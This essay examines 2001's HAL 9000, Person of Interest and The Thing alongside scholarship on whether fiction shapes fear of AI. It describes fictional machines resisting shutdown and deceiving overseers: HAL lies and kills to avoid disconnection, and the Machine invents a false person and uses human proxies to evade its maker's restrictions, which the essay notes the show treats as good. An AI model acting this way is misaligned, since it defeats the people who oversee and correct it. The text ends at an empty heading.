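# HAL 9000, Person of Interest and The Thing: how fiction about hostile machines bears on public fear of AI

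## The three stories and the claim that they shape fear of AI

Science fiction portrayed machines that escape human control long before anyone built a computer, and many scholars, journalists and institutions believe that such stories shape public opinion of artificial intelligence (AI). *Exploring the facts behind the fiction*, a University of Edinburgh page about a 2023 film festival, states as fact that "what we see on screen shapes our opinions on artificial intelligence". Some of the most familiar images of an intelligence beyond human control come from the film featuring the computer HAL 9000, the television series *Person of Interest*, and a group of stories about a creature called the Thing.

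HAL 9000 is the computer that runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which Stanley Kubrick directed and co-wrote with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. HAL reports a fault that seems not to exist, learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew.

Jonathan Nolan created *Person of Interest*, which CBS broadcast from 2011 to 2016. In the series, the programmer Harold Finch builds a surveillance system, the Machine, that predicts terrorist attacks for the US government, and he privately uses it to prevent ordinary murders. A rival system, Samaritan, then sets out to reshape society, sometimes by violence, and to destroy the Machine.

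The Thing first appeared in August 1938 in *Who Goes There?*, a novella that John W. Campbell published under the pen name Don A. Stuart. Researchers at an Antarctic station thaw an alien that can absorb and imitate any living being, and they can no longer tell which of their colleagues are human. Christian Nyby directed the first film version, *The Thing from Another World*, in 1951. John Carpenter directed *The Thing* in 1982, and another film followed in 2011.

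The three stories differ in how well they fit a description often given of this kind of fiction, that a creation turns on its creators. HAL kills astronauts who had no part in building it, the Machine protects its maker, and the Thing is an alien with no maker. The Thing therefore bears on AI only by analogy. Paula Murphy, who lectures on film at Dublin City University and wrote the study *AI in the Movies* (2024), drew that analogy in an interview with Gregory (2024), published under the same title. She said that characters in the 1951 film have to ask whether the creature is human or inhuman, a question that recurs in films about AI.

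### The older story of rebellion

The earliest artificial servants in literature were loyal. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, issued *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* in November 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report begins its history with the golden attendants who faithfully serve the god Hephaestus in Homer's *Iliad*. It takes Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) as the model for stories in which the creation rebels, even though Shelley's creature is flesh and blood. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov later called the fear of such a rebellion the "Frankenstein complex".

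Samuel Butler applied the worry to machines. In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, Bob Mondello, film critic of the American broadcaster NPR, recounts an 1863 article in which Butler noted that people had invented machines to serve them but now spent more and more of their time fuelling, tending and repairing the machines. Butler wondered whether, over thousands of years, people might evolve into creatures that depended on their devices. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) develops the idea over several chapters. The danger Butler describes is dependence, which can arise without any attack. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", added the attack, with manufactured workers who rise up and destroy their masters.

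Murphy examined more than 50 films from the 1950s to 2020 and found that they steadily repeat that plot, as she summarised for The Conversation (2024). The setting changes with the decade, from the cold war in the 1950s to the space race in the 1960s and 1970s, video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. The fear hardly changes. People in these films worry that AIs cannot be trusted, will rebel, and will try to become the masters. Murphy calls HAL probably the best-known case.

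Contrary to a common account, HAL was not the first thinking machine to do harm on screen. Murphy's chronology lists an evil supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy* (1957) and another, Alpha 60, in Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965). Mondello says HAL shocked audiences in 1968 because film robots until then had been strong, stupid and under somebody else's orders. HAL may well have shocked people, but that description does not fit the two earlier computers.

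Murphy's sample includes exceptions. Robby the Robot defeats the supercomputer in *The Invisible Boy*, and the small rubbish-collecting robot of *WALL-E* (2008) is lovable. She also finds more positive portrayals in recent decades, along with more films that question the fear. Her study covers only films about human-level AI, meaning characters with a self, desires and a moral code of their own. Such characters suit a rebellion plot far better than simpler software does, so the pattern may not hold for other portrayals of computers on screen.

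A speaker at one of the workshops behind the Royal Society report presented a similar result from a different method, an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles. Control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in the films about AI. Both results concern mainly Western film. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the press release for the report, contrasts the Terminator, the killer robot of the American film series, with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat who represents intelligent machines in Japan. Japanese stories more often present the machine as a friend or a tool, so a story about an intelligent machine does not have to make it rebel.

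### Three questions in one claim

The claim that fiction shapes fear of AI contains at least three questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether people who watch or read such stories end up more afraid of AI than they would otherwise be. The stories could also reduce fear, if a fear that people associate with films comes to look childish.

Another question is whether fiction changes what people are afraid of. After a film, someone might be exactly as worried as before, but about armed robots instead of a computer program that unfairly rejects job applications. A survey that measures only how concerned people are would miss this change.

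The remaining question is whether the stories describe real systems correctly, which doesn't depend on how much they frighten audiences. A story could, for example, correctly show a system hindering people from switching it off but be wrong about why this happens.

### What the main positions are

The Royal Society argues that distorted stories about AI do harm. It reasons that most people know little about how AI works, so they form expectations from the applications they have used and the stories in circulation. Those stories favour extremes, partly because conflict holds an audience better than a perfect world does, and partly because studios finance films that resemble earlier successes. False fears then draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Policymakers who share these fears, or respond to voters who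 do, may regulate the wrong things. Exaggerated hopes also do harm, by creating a bubble of expectation that bursts.

The report also credits fiction with inspiring researchers and opening debate, and it rejects any attempt to control stories. Some participants compared AI with nuclear power and thought public fear had helped make safety part of the nuclear industry's culture.

The Royal Society's report, though, offers little evidence about the effects of these stories. The Society drew its findings from four workshops with more than 150 experts between May 2017 and May 2018, said that the report was not a systematic review, and asked for further research into those effects. Each step in the argument is plausible but still needs testing. Some of the criticisms also don't fit HAL or *Person of Interest*. The Society objects to giving AI a human body, but HAL is a voice and a camera lens,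 and the Machine is a surveillance network. It worries that fiction distracts from privacy, which is a central subject of *Person of Interest*. It also judged much of what fiction depicts to be decades or centuries away, but it was assessing the technology of 2018. The Society has since archived the project's web page, *AI narratives*, with a notice that the page may not reflect current thinking.

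Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who specialises in science fiction, objects to reading these stories as forecasts at all. In *Terminator won't save us*, an essay for the Berlin research institute HIIG, she argues that films about robots are about us. They express old wishes and fears about making an artificial being, and they use the robot to represent people whom society treats as outsiders. The AI in such plots has to be almighty or magical, whereas she describes actual AI as a technical tool for translation, logistics or cancer detection. Its real dangers are like those of American predictive policing, where software trained on past records directs police towards the groups they suspected before.

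Hermann develops the point in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024). Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, represents fear of a totalitarian and exploitative government under which nobody can dissent. Her best example is the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which an AI named Indra replaces the people who run the world government in the novel. She suspects that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would likewise put an AI in charge of the court.

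Others share this view, some in a stronger form. *Fictionalizing the Robot and Artificial Intelligence* argues that an imaginary film about robots kept as household slaves is about how people treat the underprivileged and has nothing to do with future robots. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) argues that literal readings of fiction have done damage in the real world. She adds that Kubrick himself had fallen for a story AI scientists were telling when he made *2001*. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, advised on the film. If she is right, the influence between AI research and film began with the researchers.

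Hermann's readings are persuasive as criticism, but they do not show how ordinary viewers understand the films, and a metaphor for bad government may still describe a machine accurately. She concedes some of this in the 2024 essay, where she accepts that fictional AI can express real fears of uncontrolled technology as well as wider worries about power.

A third group of writers regards at least some of the stories as useful warnings. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) quotes the novelist Chen Qiufan as saying that speculative stories can warn readers and also prompt empathy and thought, though it says apocalyptic ones may weaken confidence in useful applications. Murphy holds a moderate version of this view. She told Gregory that we can learn only a limited amount about the real future from films, because they tend to feature AIs that resemble people, but that films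 are still useful for prompting discussion.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, dismisses *Terminator* as a fairy tale about a malevolent machine but names *2001* among the films with subtler and more rational AIs. In his account, the serious argument about risk is that a very capable system could harm people through indifference, because their welfare plays no part in the goal it pursues. He adds that bad fiction does harm when critics attack a film's plot, believe they have refuted the researchers, and dismiss the whole subject, a problem the Royal Society does not stress. By that reasoning, *Terminator* may have made some people less worried than they should be.

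Eden and Hermann agree that nobody should take *Terminator* as a forecast. They disagree about the dangers of real machines, which film criticism cannot settle. Hermann, in the earlier essay, argues that the real problems are bias, bad data and weak regulation, and that talk of an uncontrollable force is a distraction. Eden still considers it a serious possibility that a system will escape control, though with a duller motive than the ones in the films.

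### Real systems, and what each kind of evidence can show

Most of the AI systems in today's public debate are built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one likely piece at a time. That text includes novels, film scripts and arguments about HAL. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. For example, an agent asked to repair a faulty program may read the files, change some code, run a test, look at the result and try again.

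Oversight means the ways people watch, correct or stop an AI system, such as logs of its actions, a rule that a person must approve certain steps, or an off switch. Alignment is how closely a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A system can be poorly aligned without hatred or even a mind. For example, a cleaning robot is poorly aligned if it hides dirt under the carpet because it is rewarded for a floor that looks clean to its sensor.

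Interviews and surveys can show what people fear and whether they mention films when explaining it, but they are weak evidence of what causes the fear. A person who already distrusts computers may seek out films about evil ones, and a person who mentions the Terminator may only want a quick way to describe a worry that came from the news. Experiments address this by randomly assigning people to see a story or something else, so a difference afterwards probably comes from the story. However, they usually measure responses soon after a single exposure, not the effects of a lifetime of watching television.

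Press articles, campaigns and policy documents show who uses the stories and for what purpose. A minister's mention of HAL in a speech shows that the minister expected listeners to recognise the name, not that the film led to the policy.

Judging whether the stories describe real systems correctly requires evidence about those systems. In laboratory tests, researchers put a model in a constructed situation, often one with a conflict or a threat of shutdown, and record what it does. These tests can show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions bring it out, but they give a poor estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the situations are built to provoke it. Training experiments change the text a model learns from and compare the results. They can show whether stories about hostile AI make a model behave differently, which would mean that fiction had helped to produce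 what it depicts. Incident reports describe what AI agents did on real computer networks, outside any planned test. They are the most direct evidence that something has happened, but they cover only the cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and are sometimes written by the company whose system was responsible.

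## HAL 9000 and its conflicting orders

No character in *2001* explains why HAL kills the crew. Outside the film, Kubrick and Clarke gave different reasons. A viewer who thinks HAL wanted power will draw a different lesson about AI than one who thinks officials gave HAL impossible orders.

### What happens in the film

Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake on the spaceship *Discovery*, and three more are in hibernation. HAL knows the purpose of the voyage, but Bowman and Poole do not. Scientists have dug up a black slab that an alien intelligence left on the Moon, and the slab has sent a signal towards Jupiter.

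In a television interview early in the voyage, HAL says that computers in its series are, for all practical purposes, incapable of error. The interviewer thinks he hears pride in the answer and asks Bowman whether HAL has emotions. Bowman replies that HAL acts as if it does because its programmers wanted it to be easier to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

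Later HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and mentions rumours of something found on the Moon. HAL knows the rumours are true. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling a psychological report on the crew. HAL agrees, then breaks off to announce that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

Bowman fetches the unit from outside the ship, and tests find nothing wrong with it. HAL calls this puzzling and suggests putting the unit back to see whether it fails. Mission Control accepts the plan but adds that results from an identical computer on Earth suggest HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames the disagreement on human error.

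The two astronauts shut themselves in one of the ship's small pods, where they think HAL can't hear them. PASTCF's *Reflecting on Hal-9000* sets out their reasoning. If the unit keeps working, HAL was wrong about it and may be wrong about any of the functions it controls. They decide that they will have to disconnect HAL in that case, but it reads their lips through the pod's window.

When Poole goes out to replace the unit, HAL kills him with his own pod. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body but forgets his helmet. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping astronauts. It then refuses to let Bowman back in. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* transcribes the dialogue in which HAL explains that the mission is too important for Bowman to jeopardise and that it knows Bowman and Poole were planning to disconnect it.

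Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one at a time. HAL assures him that it is enthusiastic about the mission, says that it is afraid, and finally sings a song it learned in its earliest training. An online essay also titled *2001* points out that Bowman works almost without a word, as HAL did when it killed the sleepers. As HAL shuts down, a recording from Mission Control starts to play, revealing the purpose of the voyage and stating that only HAL had known it during the flight.

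### Kubrick's explanation: a nervous breakdown

Kubrick generally refused to interpret the film. He declined to give Playboy (1968) his own reading because he thought it would tie viewers to his version. He was more forthcoming about HAL in an interview with the journalist Joseph Gelmis, which appears in Gelmis's *The Film Director as Superstar*. Kubrick said that HAL had an emotional crisis because it "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". He added that, according to most advanced computer theorists, a machine that was cleverer than people and learned from experience would inevitably develop something like fear, love, hate and envy. He said such a machine could have a nervous breakdown, as HAL did.

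In Kubrick's account, the danger comes from building a machine with emotions, not from secret orders. If he is right, better instructions would not remove it.

Several moments in the film fit his explanation. HAL boasts about its record and blames human error when its twin disagrees. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* also connects the explanation with HAL's claim that no computer of its kind has ever made an error. But wounded pride explains only what HAL does once people doubt it. HAL misjudged the AE-35 unit before anyone questioned its competence, so something else must have caused that mistake.

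Some viewers credit Kubrick with a colder idea, that HAL ranks its orders and lets those from Mission Control override the rest. A columnist in Mind Matters (2026), an online magazine about natural and artificial intelligence, calls this Kubrick's interpretation and finds it more believable than a machine with a conscience. HAL's remark about the importance of the mission supports this reading, but Kubrick contradicted it when he described HAL to Gelmis as neurotic.

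### Clarke's explanation: truth and concealment

Clarke's novel came out in June 1968, two months after the film, and chapter 27 gives HAL's point of view. HAL's makers built it to handle information accurately, but its orders required it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. According to the summary of the novel in Shmoop's *Need to Know*, officials wanted this secrecy because they feared the two men might give something away when they talked to people on Earth.

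Clarke compares the effect on HAL to guilt. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' study guide to *2001*, HAL has been "living a lie" for a hundred million miles and knows that its colleagues will soon find out. The strain causes it to make mistakes, including the false alarm about the antenna, which it would deny, much as a neurotic might not notice his own symptoms. Clarke writes that HAL could not even conceive of a deliberate error, whereas the Mind Matters column calls the alarm a lie and says that HAL kills Poole to cover it up.

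According to LitCharts' chapter summary, HAL might have endured the conflict without resorting to murder if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. HAL has never been unconscious and believes disconnection is death. Clarke also gives HAL standing orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency, a cause that people who retell the story often leave out. Because of these orders, HAL doesn't have to invent the idea of a voyage without a crew.

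The killings also differ between the novel and the film. In the novel, Bowman starts to wake the sleeping astronauts after Poole's death, and HAL opens the airlocks and lets the ship's air escape. Once awake, the astronauts could help disconnect HAL. In the film nobody is waking them, so their deaths are much harder to explain as self-protection.

Bowman partly forgives HAL once he understands. In a line from chapter 31 that LitCharts also quotes, he reflects that if such a thing could happen to a man, it could happen to HAL, and his sense of betrayal starts to fade.

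### Dr Chandra's diagnosis: orders to conceal

Clarke returned to the question in his novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which Peter Hyams filmed in 1984. Dr Chandra, who created HAL, travels to the abandoned *Discovery* and restarts the computer. He finds that HAL was built to process information "without distortion or concealment" but then received orders to conceal the slab for reasons of national security. Clarke calls the resulting fault a Hofstadter-Moebius loop, a term he invented, and says that it made HAL paranoid.

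HAL has orders to inform the crew fully and accurately, but never to inform them about the slab. It can't obey both orders while the crew is alive. If the crew is dead, HAL breaks neither order, because there is nobody left to inform or to keep the secret from.

HAL can choose this solution only if no stronger rule protects the crew. In an early version of the story, the computer, then called Socrates, refuses during a demonstration to turn off the oxygen of two hibernating men. It cites the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. The finished HAL does almost exactly what Socrates refused to do. *Daisy, Daisy, I’m Crazy* (Szczerbakiewicz, 2026), a study of whether HAL is a hostile AI assistant, opens with Asimov's laws as stated in his story "Runaround". The robot in that story also has conflicting orders, but it only walks in circles.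 A contradiction can make a machine useless without making it dangerous, so Chandra's diagnosis also depends on how little weight HAL's instructions gave to the lives of the crew.

In the 1984 film, Chandra blames the officials who told HAL to lie, complaining that they find lying easy. In the novel the order comes from Heywood Floyd, the official responsible for the mission, while in the film it comes from the White House and Floyd is innocent.

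The end of *2010* tests the diagnosis. The crew needs HAL to fire *Discovery*'s engines so that they can escape, although the ship and HAL will then be destroyed. In the film, they first lie to HAL about the danger, but Chandra eventually tells it the truth and HAL carries out the launch. Another column in Mind Matters (2026) describes how Chandra afterwards hands Floyd a hidden device for cutting HAL off, which Floyd had meant to use if HAL turned on them. The columnist calls Chandra's conduct terrible because everyone would have died if he had been wrong about HAL. Since Clarke decided the outcome, the scene shows what he thought was wrong with HAL but has no bearing on whether honesty would make a real system safe.

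### How well the film supports each reading

The idea that HAL has ambitions of its own has the least support. HAL never tries to rule anyone and states no goal beyond the mission and its own continued operation. In the television interview, it says it hopes only to be put to the fullest possible use. It kills people to keep running, but by its own account it wants to keep running so that it can finish the job people gave it.

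The evidence for a fault in HAL's instructions is indirect. HAL reports the failing unit while it is probing what Bowman suspects about the secret, and the recording that reveals the secret plays as HAL shuts down. This timing suggests a link between the secret and the breakdown, but no character makes that connection or says that HAL was under orders to lie.

According to The Take, early drafts of the script already suggested that authorities on Earth had told HAL to withhold information, so Clarke did not simply add this explanation later. Kubrick told Gelmis that the novel grew out of a 130-page prose treatment that he and Clarke had written at the outset, and that the screenplay then moved away from the treatment. Kubrick also gradually removed the narrator. He probably cut the explanation about conflicting orders along with much else that the early versions spelled out. Clarke's account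 is therefore a good guide to how the two men first conceived the story, but not to what Kubrick finally wanted the audience to think.

Blaming the instructions doesn't rule out blaming people, because someone had to write them. The film gives some grounds for thinking the planners should have known better. They put one computer in charge of the doors and the sleepers' air, so the system that the crew might need to disconnect was also keeping them alive. Part of the oversight worked, since the twin computer on Earth detected HAL's mistake and Mission Control passed the warning on at once, but the crew had no safe way to act on it.

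Each explanation also calls for a different remedy. If HAL had ambitions of its own, the remedy is a reliable off switch, or not building such a machine at all. If its instructions were faulty, the remedy is to check them for contradictions before launch. If the officials were at fault, the remedy is to hold them responsible, since reprogramming HAL would leave the next computer exposed to the same kind of order.

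### What the scientific advisers contributed

Heffernan argues that Kubrick had fallen for a story AI scientists were telling, so it matters what Kubrick's advisers told him. The surviving accounts suggest that the advisers helped make HAL plausible but had little to do with its breakdown.

On 22 September 1965 Kubrick wrote to his colleague Roger Caras asking for a "mad computer expert" who could help with dialogue and jargon, and wondered whether IBM could lend someone. The memo appears in the BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks ‘mad computer expert’*. IBM did help with the film. When the company learned that the plot included a murderous computer, it asked only that nobody connect the failure with its products.

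In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011, Marvin Minsky says that Kubrick first came to ask him about computer graphics, but later decided, correctly in Minsky's view, that animators would do the screens better by hand. Kubrick also asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky remembers answering that their voices would be good but that they probably wouldn't understand much of what they were saying.

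Jeremy Bernstein, who wrote about the production while it was under way, gave a different impression. In the passage that the blog Afflictor reprints, Kubrick asks Minsky whether what he plans for his computers to do is likely by 2001, and is pleased to hear that it is. Minsky was speaking some 45 years later, when he knew how the forecast had turned out, so he may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

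Minsky had little influence on the plot in any case. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, he says that Kubrick would not tell him the story and that he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. His most visible contribution was a drawing of the pod's mechanical hands, which he made on the back of an envelope during about three days with the production, as he recalls in *I created part of 2001* (Minsky, 2011). David Stork, who edited a book about HAL, nevertheless wrote that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. That may be true of how the technology looks and what it can do, but hardly of HAL's breakdown, which Minsky had not heard about.

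The other adviser was I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. In a mid-1960s paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the definition and confirms that Kubrick consulted Good.

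An essay copied on the Longterm Wiki goes further and credits Good, instead of Kubrick or Clarke, with creating HAL. The film gives little reason to believe this, because HAL never improves itself or designs a successor, which is the central idea of Good's paper. An obituary, *Professor Jack Good*, claims more modestly that Clarke quoted the paper to explain how HAL had acquired a mind. It also says that Good worked for Kubrick after moving to America in 1967. That timing is doubtful, because Kubrick had finished filming the actors in June 1966 and a photograph in the Longterm Wiki's essay shows Good on the set.

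Heffernan's argument still has some support. Kubrick told Gelmis that computer theorists had given him the idea that machines would inevitably have emotions, and his explanation of HAL depends on it. He did not name the theorists, so nobody can confidently trace the idea to Minsky or Good.

### Dennett on who is to blame

The American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett (1997) considered HAL as a possible defendant in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, a chapter of Stork's collection *HAL's Legacy*. The MIT Press later put the text online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, with an introduction by Stork (Dennett and Stork, 2020).

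Dennett begins with the legal idea of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. A killer is guilty of murder only if he acted with a culpable state of mind, such as a purpose or a belief. He doesn't have to feel anything. Dennett thinks that some computers already have purposes and beliefs in a limited sense. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the opening game of their 1996 match. But Deep Blue can only play chess and can't even consider cheating, so there is nothing to blame it for.

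A morally responsible agent also needs what Dennett calls higher-order intentionality, which means having beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. HAL seems to have this, since it remarks that it has never seen anything quite like the fault and complains of a suspicion it can't get rid of. The same ability makes deception possible, because an agent has to be able to mean what it says before it can be insincere. Dennett adds that a responsible machine would need some understanding of human life, which he expects it would have to acquire through years of learning in a body. He concludes that a computer could in principle be guilty of murder, then considers the excuses HAL's lawyer might offer.

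One excuse is insanity. If HAL has states that work like emotions, it could suffer something like an emotional disorder, and a court would reduce its responsibility as it would for a person. Another excuse is brainwashing, and Dennett asks whether HAL can still respond to reasons and new evidence. The only sign that it can't is its mistake about the antenna, which he gives little weight. A heuristic program saves time by taking shortcuts that sometimes fail, so calling a computer both heuristic and incapable of error is close to a contradiction. Dennett considers this the weakest point in Clarke's story.

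Dennett takes duress most seriously as an excuse for HAL. HAL believed that it was about to lose consciousness for good, and people may kill in self-defence. Dennett argues that Bowman's act was really assault, because Bowman removed the memory modules without destroying them. HAL's revival in *2010* supports this. But HAL may not have known that disconnection was reversible, and in that case its trainers were partly at fault for not telling it. Dennett's last argument for the defence is that if HAL believed that the mission would fail without it, and that the mission mattered more than anything else, it faced the same dilemma as a person with those beliefs.

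The defence is ingenious, but it is much stronger for the novel than for the film, because Dennett takes HAL's thoughts about disconnection from Clarke. Self-defence also does not cover the three sleeping astronauts in the film, who had threatened nobody. Only the argument from the mission could excuse their deaths, and that argument also involves the people who taught HAL what the mission was worth. Dennett says little about them, despite his title. Stork raises the point in his introduction, where he expects that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will belong to a person who uses AI for bad ends. F. Allan Hanson, in a 2009 article that PhilArchive lists as citing Dennett, discusses the view that people and their tools can act together as one composite agent. On that view, HAL and the officials who gave it orders might share responsibility.

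### How people remember HAL

Short accounts of the film usually leave out the orders, the mistake and the threat. Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* (2018), an American radio programme marking the film's anniversary, introduced HAL as an advanced AI that had "gone on a killing spree". The same week, the BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018) described an intelligent machine that rebelled against the crew. A speaker in The World's *American Icons* (2020) traced a distrust of technology "entirely" to the film.

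These descriptions are true, but they reduce the story to the part that resembles older tales of rebellion. Kubrick made that easy by leaving out the explanation, and HAL's voice contributes too. He replaced the actor Martin Balsam, who sounded too American to him, with Douglas Rain, whose accent he called bland. Rain recorded the part in a day and a half with only HAL's lines in front of him. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a University of Southern California web page, notes HAL's politeness in apologising to Poole before explaining his mistake at chess. Because HAL never raises its voice, a viewer can easily conclude that it feels nothing and has no reason to kill. Kubrick and Clarke disagreed about a good deal, but both thought that HAL was in distress.

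Some popular accounts include HAL's distress. In the American radio essay *Hal, the Computer*, Boyd calls HAL the most complex character in the film and says that its inner conflicts drove it to murder. *Hal’s Ready for His Close-up*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, treats the shot of HAL's lens as the close-up of a character who realises that his crewmates are about to betray him. These few broadcasts and essays can't show which version most people remember. The *Review* essay does highlight the part of the plot that AI researchers have since recreated in laboratory tests, where a model is given information that someone intends to switch it off.

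## Person of Interest and its two rival machines

Unlike the people who put HAL in charge of a spaceship, Harold Finch in *Person of Interest* expects trouble from the Machine while he is still building it, and he restricts what it can do. Much of the series is about the drawbacks of those restrictions and how the Machine gets around them. In the third season it acquires a rival, Samaritan, whose operators reject Finch's restrictions.

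### Surveillance data in, one number out

In the story, the US government commissions the Machine after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It searches camera footage, phone calls, emails, location data and financial transactions for signs of planned violence. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, a fan page compiled from many episodes, explains that the Machine then inserts a social security number into an FBI or NSA report with no indication of its source, which some officials know only as "Research". The number identifies a person involved in the coming violence but doesn't show whether that person is the victim or the attacker.

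The Machine classifies a case as "relevant" if it threatens national security, and the government deals with it. Ordinary murders are "irrelevant", and the Machine deletes the list of them every midnight. Finch's business partner, Nathan Ingram, can't accept this and secretly builds a back door to the list. Finch discovers the back door and closes it. Thirteen days later Ingram dies in a bombing, and Finch learns that the Machine had classified him as irrelevant. Finch reopens the back door and hires John Reese, a former CIA agent, to help the people on the list.

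Jonathan Nolan explained this design in an October 2013 interview with Smithsonian magazine, *How TV’s “Person of Interest” Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. He took much of the mechanism from Total Information Awareness, a real programme that Admiral John Poindexter had run. The writers asked how anyone could build such a system without letting officials use it against political rivals or sort citizens by their opinions. Their answer was a black box that absorbs everything and releases only the result. Nolan compared it to Gmail, whose users accept that a machine reads their messages because they are promised that no human will.

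A black box stops officials from browsing through everyone's private life, but it does little to protect the person whose number it produces. In the episode "Relevance", a government assassin named Sameen Shaw kills people based on information from "Research". She becomes a target when her partner starts asking where the information comes from.

### Why Finch is afraid: "Prophets"

The episode "Prophets", from October 2014, shows Finch starting up earlier versions of the Machine in late 2001. In October he finds extra code in the program. The Machine claims that he added it, but he is certain that the Machine did. In November another version locks Ingram out, breaks into his computer and ignores Finch's commands until Finch unplugs it. On 31 December a version that Finch has refused to let out sets fire to a server to use up his oxygen.

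According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Finch built 43 versions of the Machine. One learned to care about people, and the others tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions. In Clarke's account, officials gave HAL contradictory orders, but nobody had given such orders to Finch's versions. The danger in this episode comes from intelligence without concern for people, so Finch decides he has to teach the Machine to care.

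Finch can reject only the versions he catches. The October version told a clumsy lie about code he knew he hadn't written, and a better liar might have passed. That would be a good reason to restrict even the version that seems to care, as Finch does.

### The restrictions and how the Machine gets round them

Finch closes the Machine to outside access. Nobody can search its data, and in normal operation nobody can alter its program without reaching the hardware. This protects it from hackers and from officials who might turn it against their enemies. But the people who receive a number have to guess what it means. In the episode "4C", the Machine predicts that an assassin will crash an airliner to kill a man whose testimony would embarrass the government. An intelligence agency thinks the Machine is warning it about the man himself, so the Machine has to get Reese onto the plane on its own.

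Finch allows one exception, which is that after a catastrophic crash the Machine calls a payphone and gives whoever answers complete access for 24 hours. Decima, a private intelligence company, creates a virus to cause such a crash. The Machine responds by giving access to Reese and also to Root, a hacker and hired killer who worships it. It also impersonates an official to confirm the order to move it, then moves piece by piece over five weeks from its government site into the national power grid.

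Every night at midnight, the Machine loses its own memories as well as the irrelevant list, and 1.618 seconds later it rebuilds itself from its core code and the relevant numbers. Finch fears that a system with a continuous memory would develop beyond anything he had programmed, and calls this an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". Ingram thinks the deletion is cruel because memories make people who they are.

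The Machine gets around the deletion by inventing a businessman, Ernest Thornhill, whose company employs people to type the Machine's memories back in from printouts. The critic Abigail Nussbaum, in PopMatters' *This Is the Next World*, enjoys the scene in which Finch and Root stand among the printouts and so, in effect, inside the Machine's brain. The scheme is also a deception by the AI that viewers are supposed to trust, because the Machine has created a false person and hidden a workforce from its maker.

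Finch also denies the Machine a voice. Root accuses him of having "ripped out its voice, locked it in a cage" and handed it to corrupt people. Finch probably does this because a system that can't hold a conversation can't talk its operators into anything or tell them other people's secrets. But it also can't easily explain that something is wrong with it. When Decima's virus disrupts the Machine, its numbers arrive too late and four people die.

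The Machine gets round this restriction in stages. During the virus attack, it sends Finch the number of Ernest Thornhill, which is in effect its own. It then makes Root its "analog interface", the person through whom it gives instructions, and talks to her through an implant in her ear. After Root dies, it adopts her voice with Finch's agreement.

All of these escapes depend on people, including typists who don't know what they are typing and a hacker who would do almost anything for the Machine. Finch restricted the program itself but didn't prevent it from hiring people. The writers treat most of the escapes as good news because this version happens to be kind, but the same methods would have worked for the version that tried to suffocate Finch.

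### A choice under time pressure: "If-Then-Else"

In "If-Then-Else" (January 2015), Samaritan attacks the stock exchange, and its gunmen trap Finch, Reese, Root and the detective Lionel Fusco as they try to prevent an economic collapse. The picture freezes as the Machine starts to evaluate strategies. It simulates a plan to its end, sees who dies, then returns to the present and tries another. It can also simplify a simulation to process it faster. The simulated plans keep ending in disaster until it finds one that might save most of the team. In reality, Samaritan's agents shoot Shaw, who has by now joined Finch, and capture her.

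Between the simulations, flashbacks show Finch teaching the Machine chess. He tells it that he dislikes the game, which comes from a time when people believed a king was worth more than a pawn. "Real people aren't pieces", he says, and nobody may sacrifice them. Nussbaum argues in PopMatters that the Machine needs this lesson because it lives through every option it rejects. A mind that has watched its friends die in countless simulations could easily stop valuing any one of them.

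Finch teaches the Machine that everyone is equally valuable and that no one should be sacrificed. In the episode, the second principle is harder to apply than the first. The Machine can value everyone equally and still choose the plan that saves the most people, but a ban on sacrificing anyone doesn't help it choose when it expects to lose somebody whatever it does. It ends up searching through possible moves much as a chess player would, and Finch's teaching affects only how it judges the results.

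Nussbaum, who has a background in computer science, exaggerates in calling the decision tree a core component of all real-world AI design. Chess programs such as Deep Blue search through trees of possible moves, but a language model doesn't need to search a tree.

### Samaritan comes online: "Deus Ex Machina"

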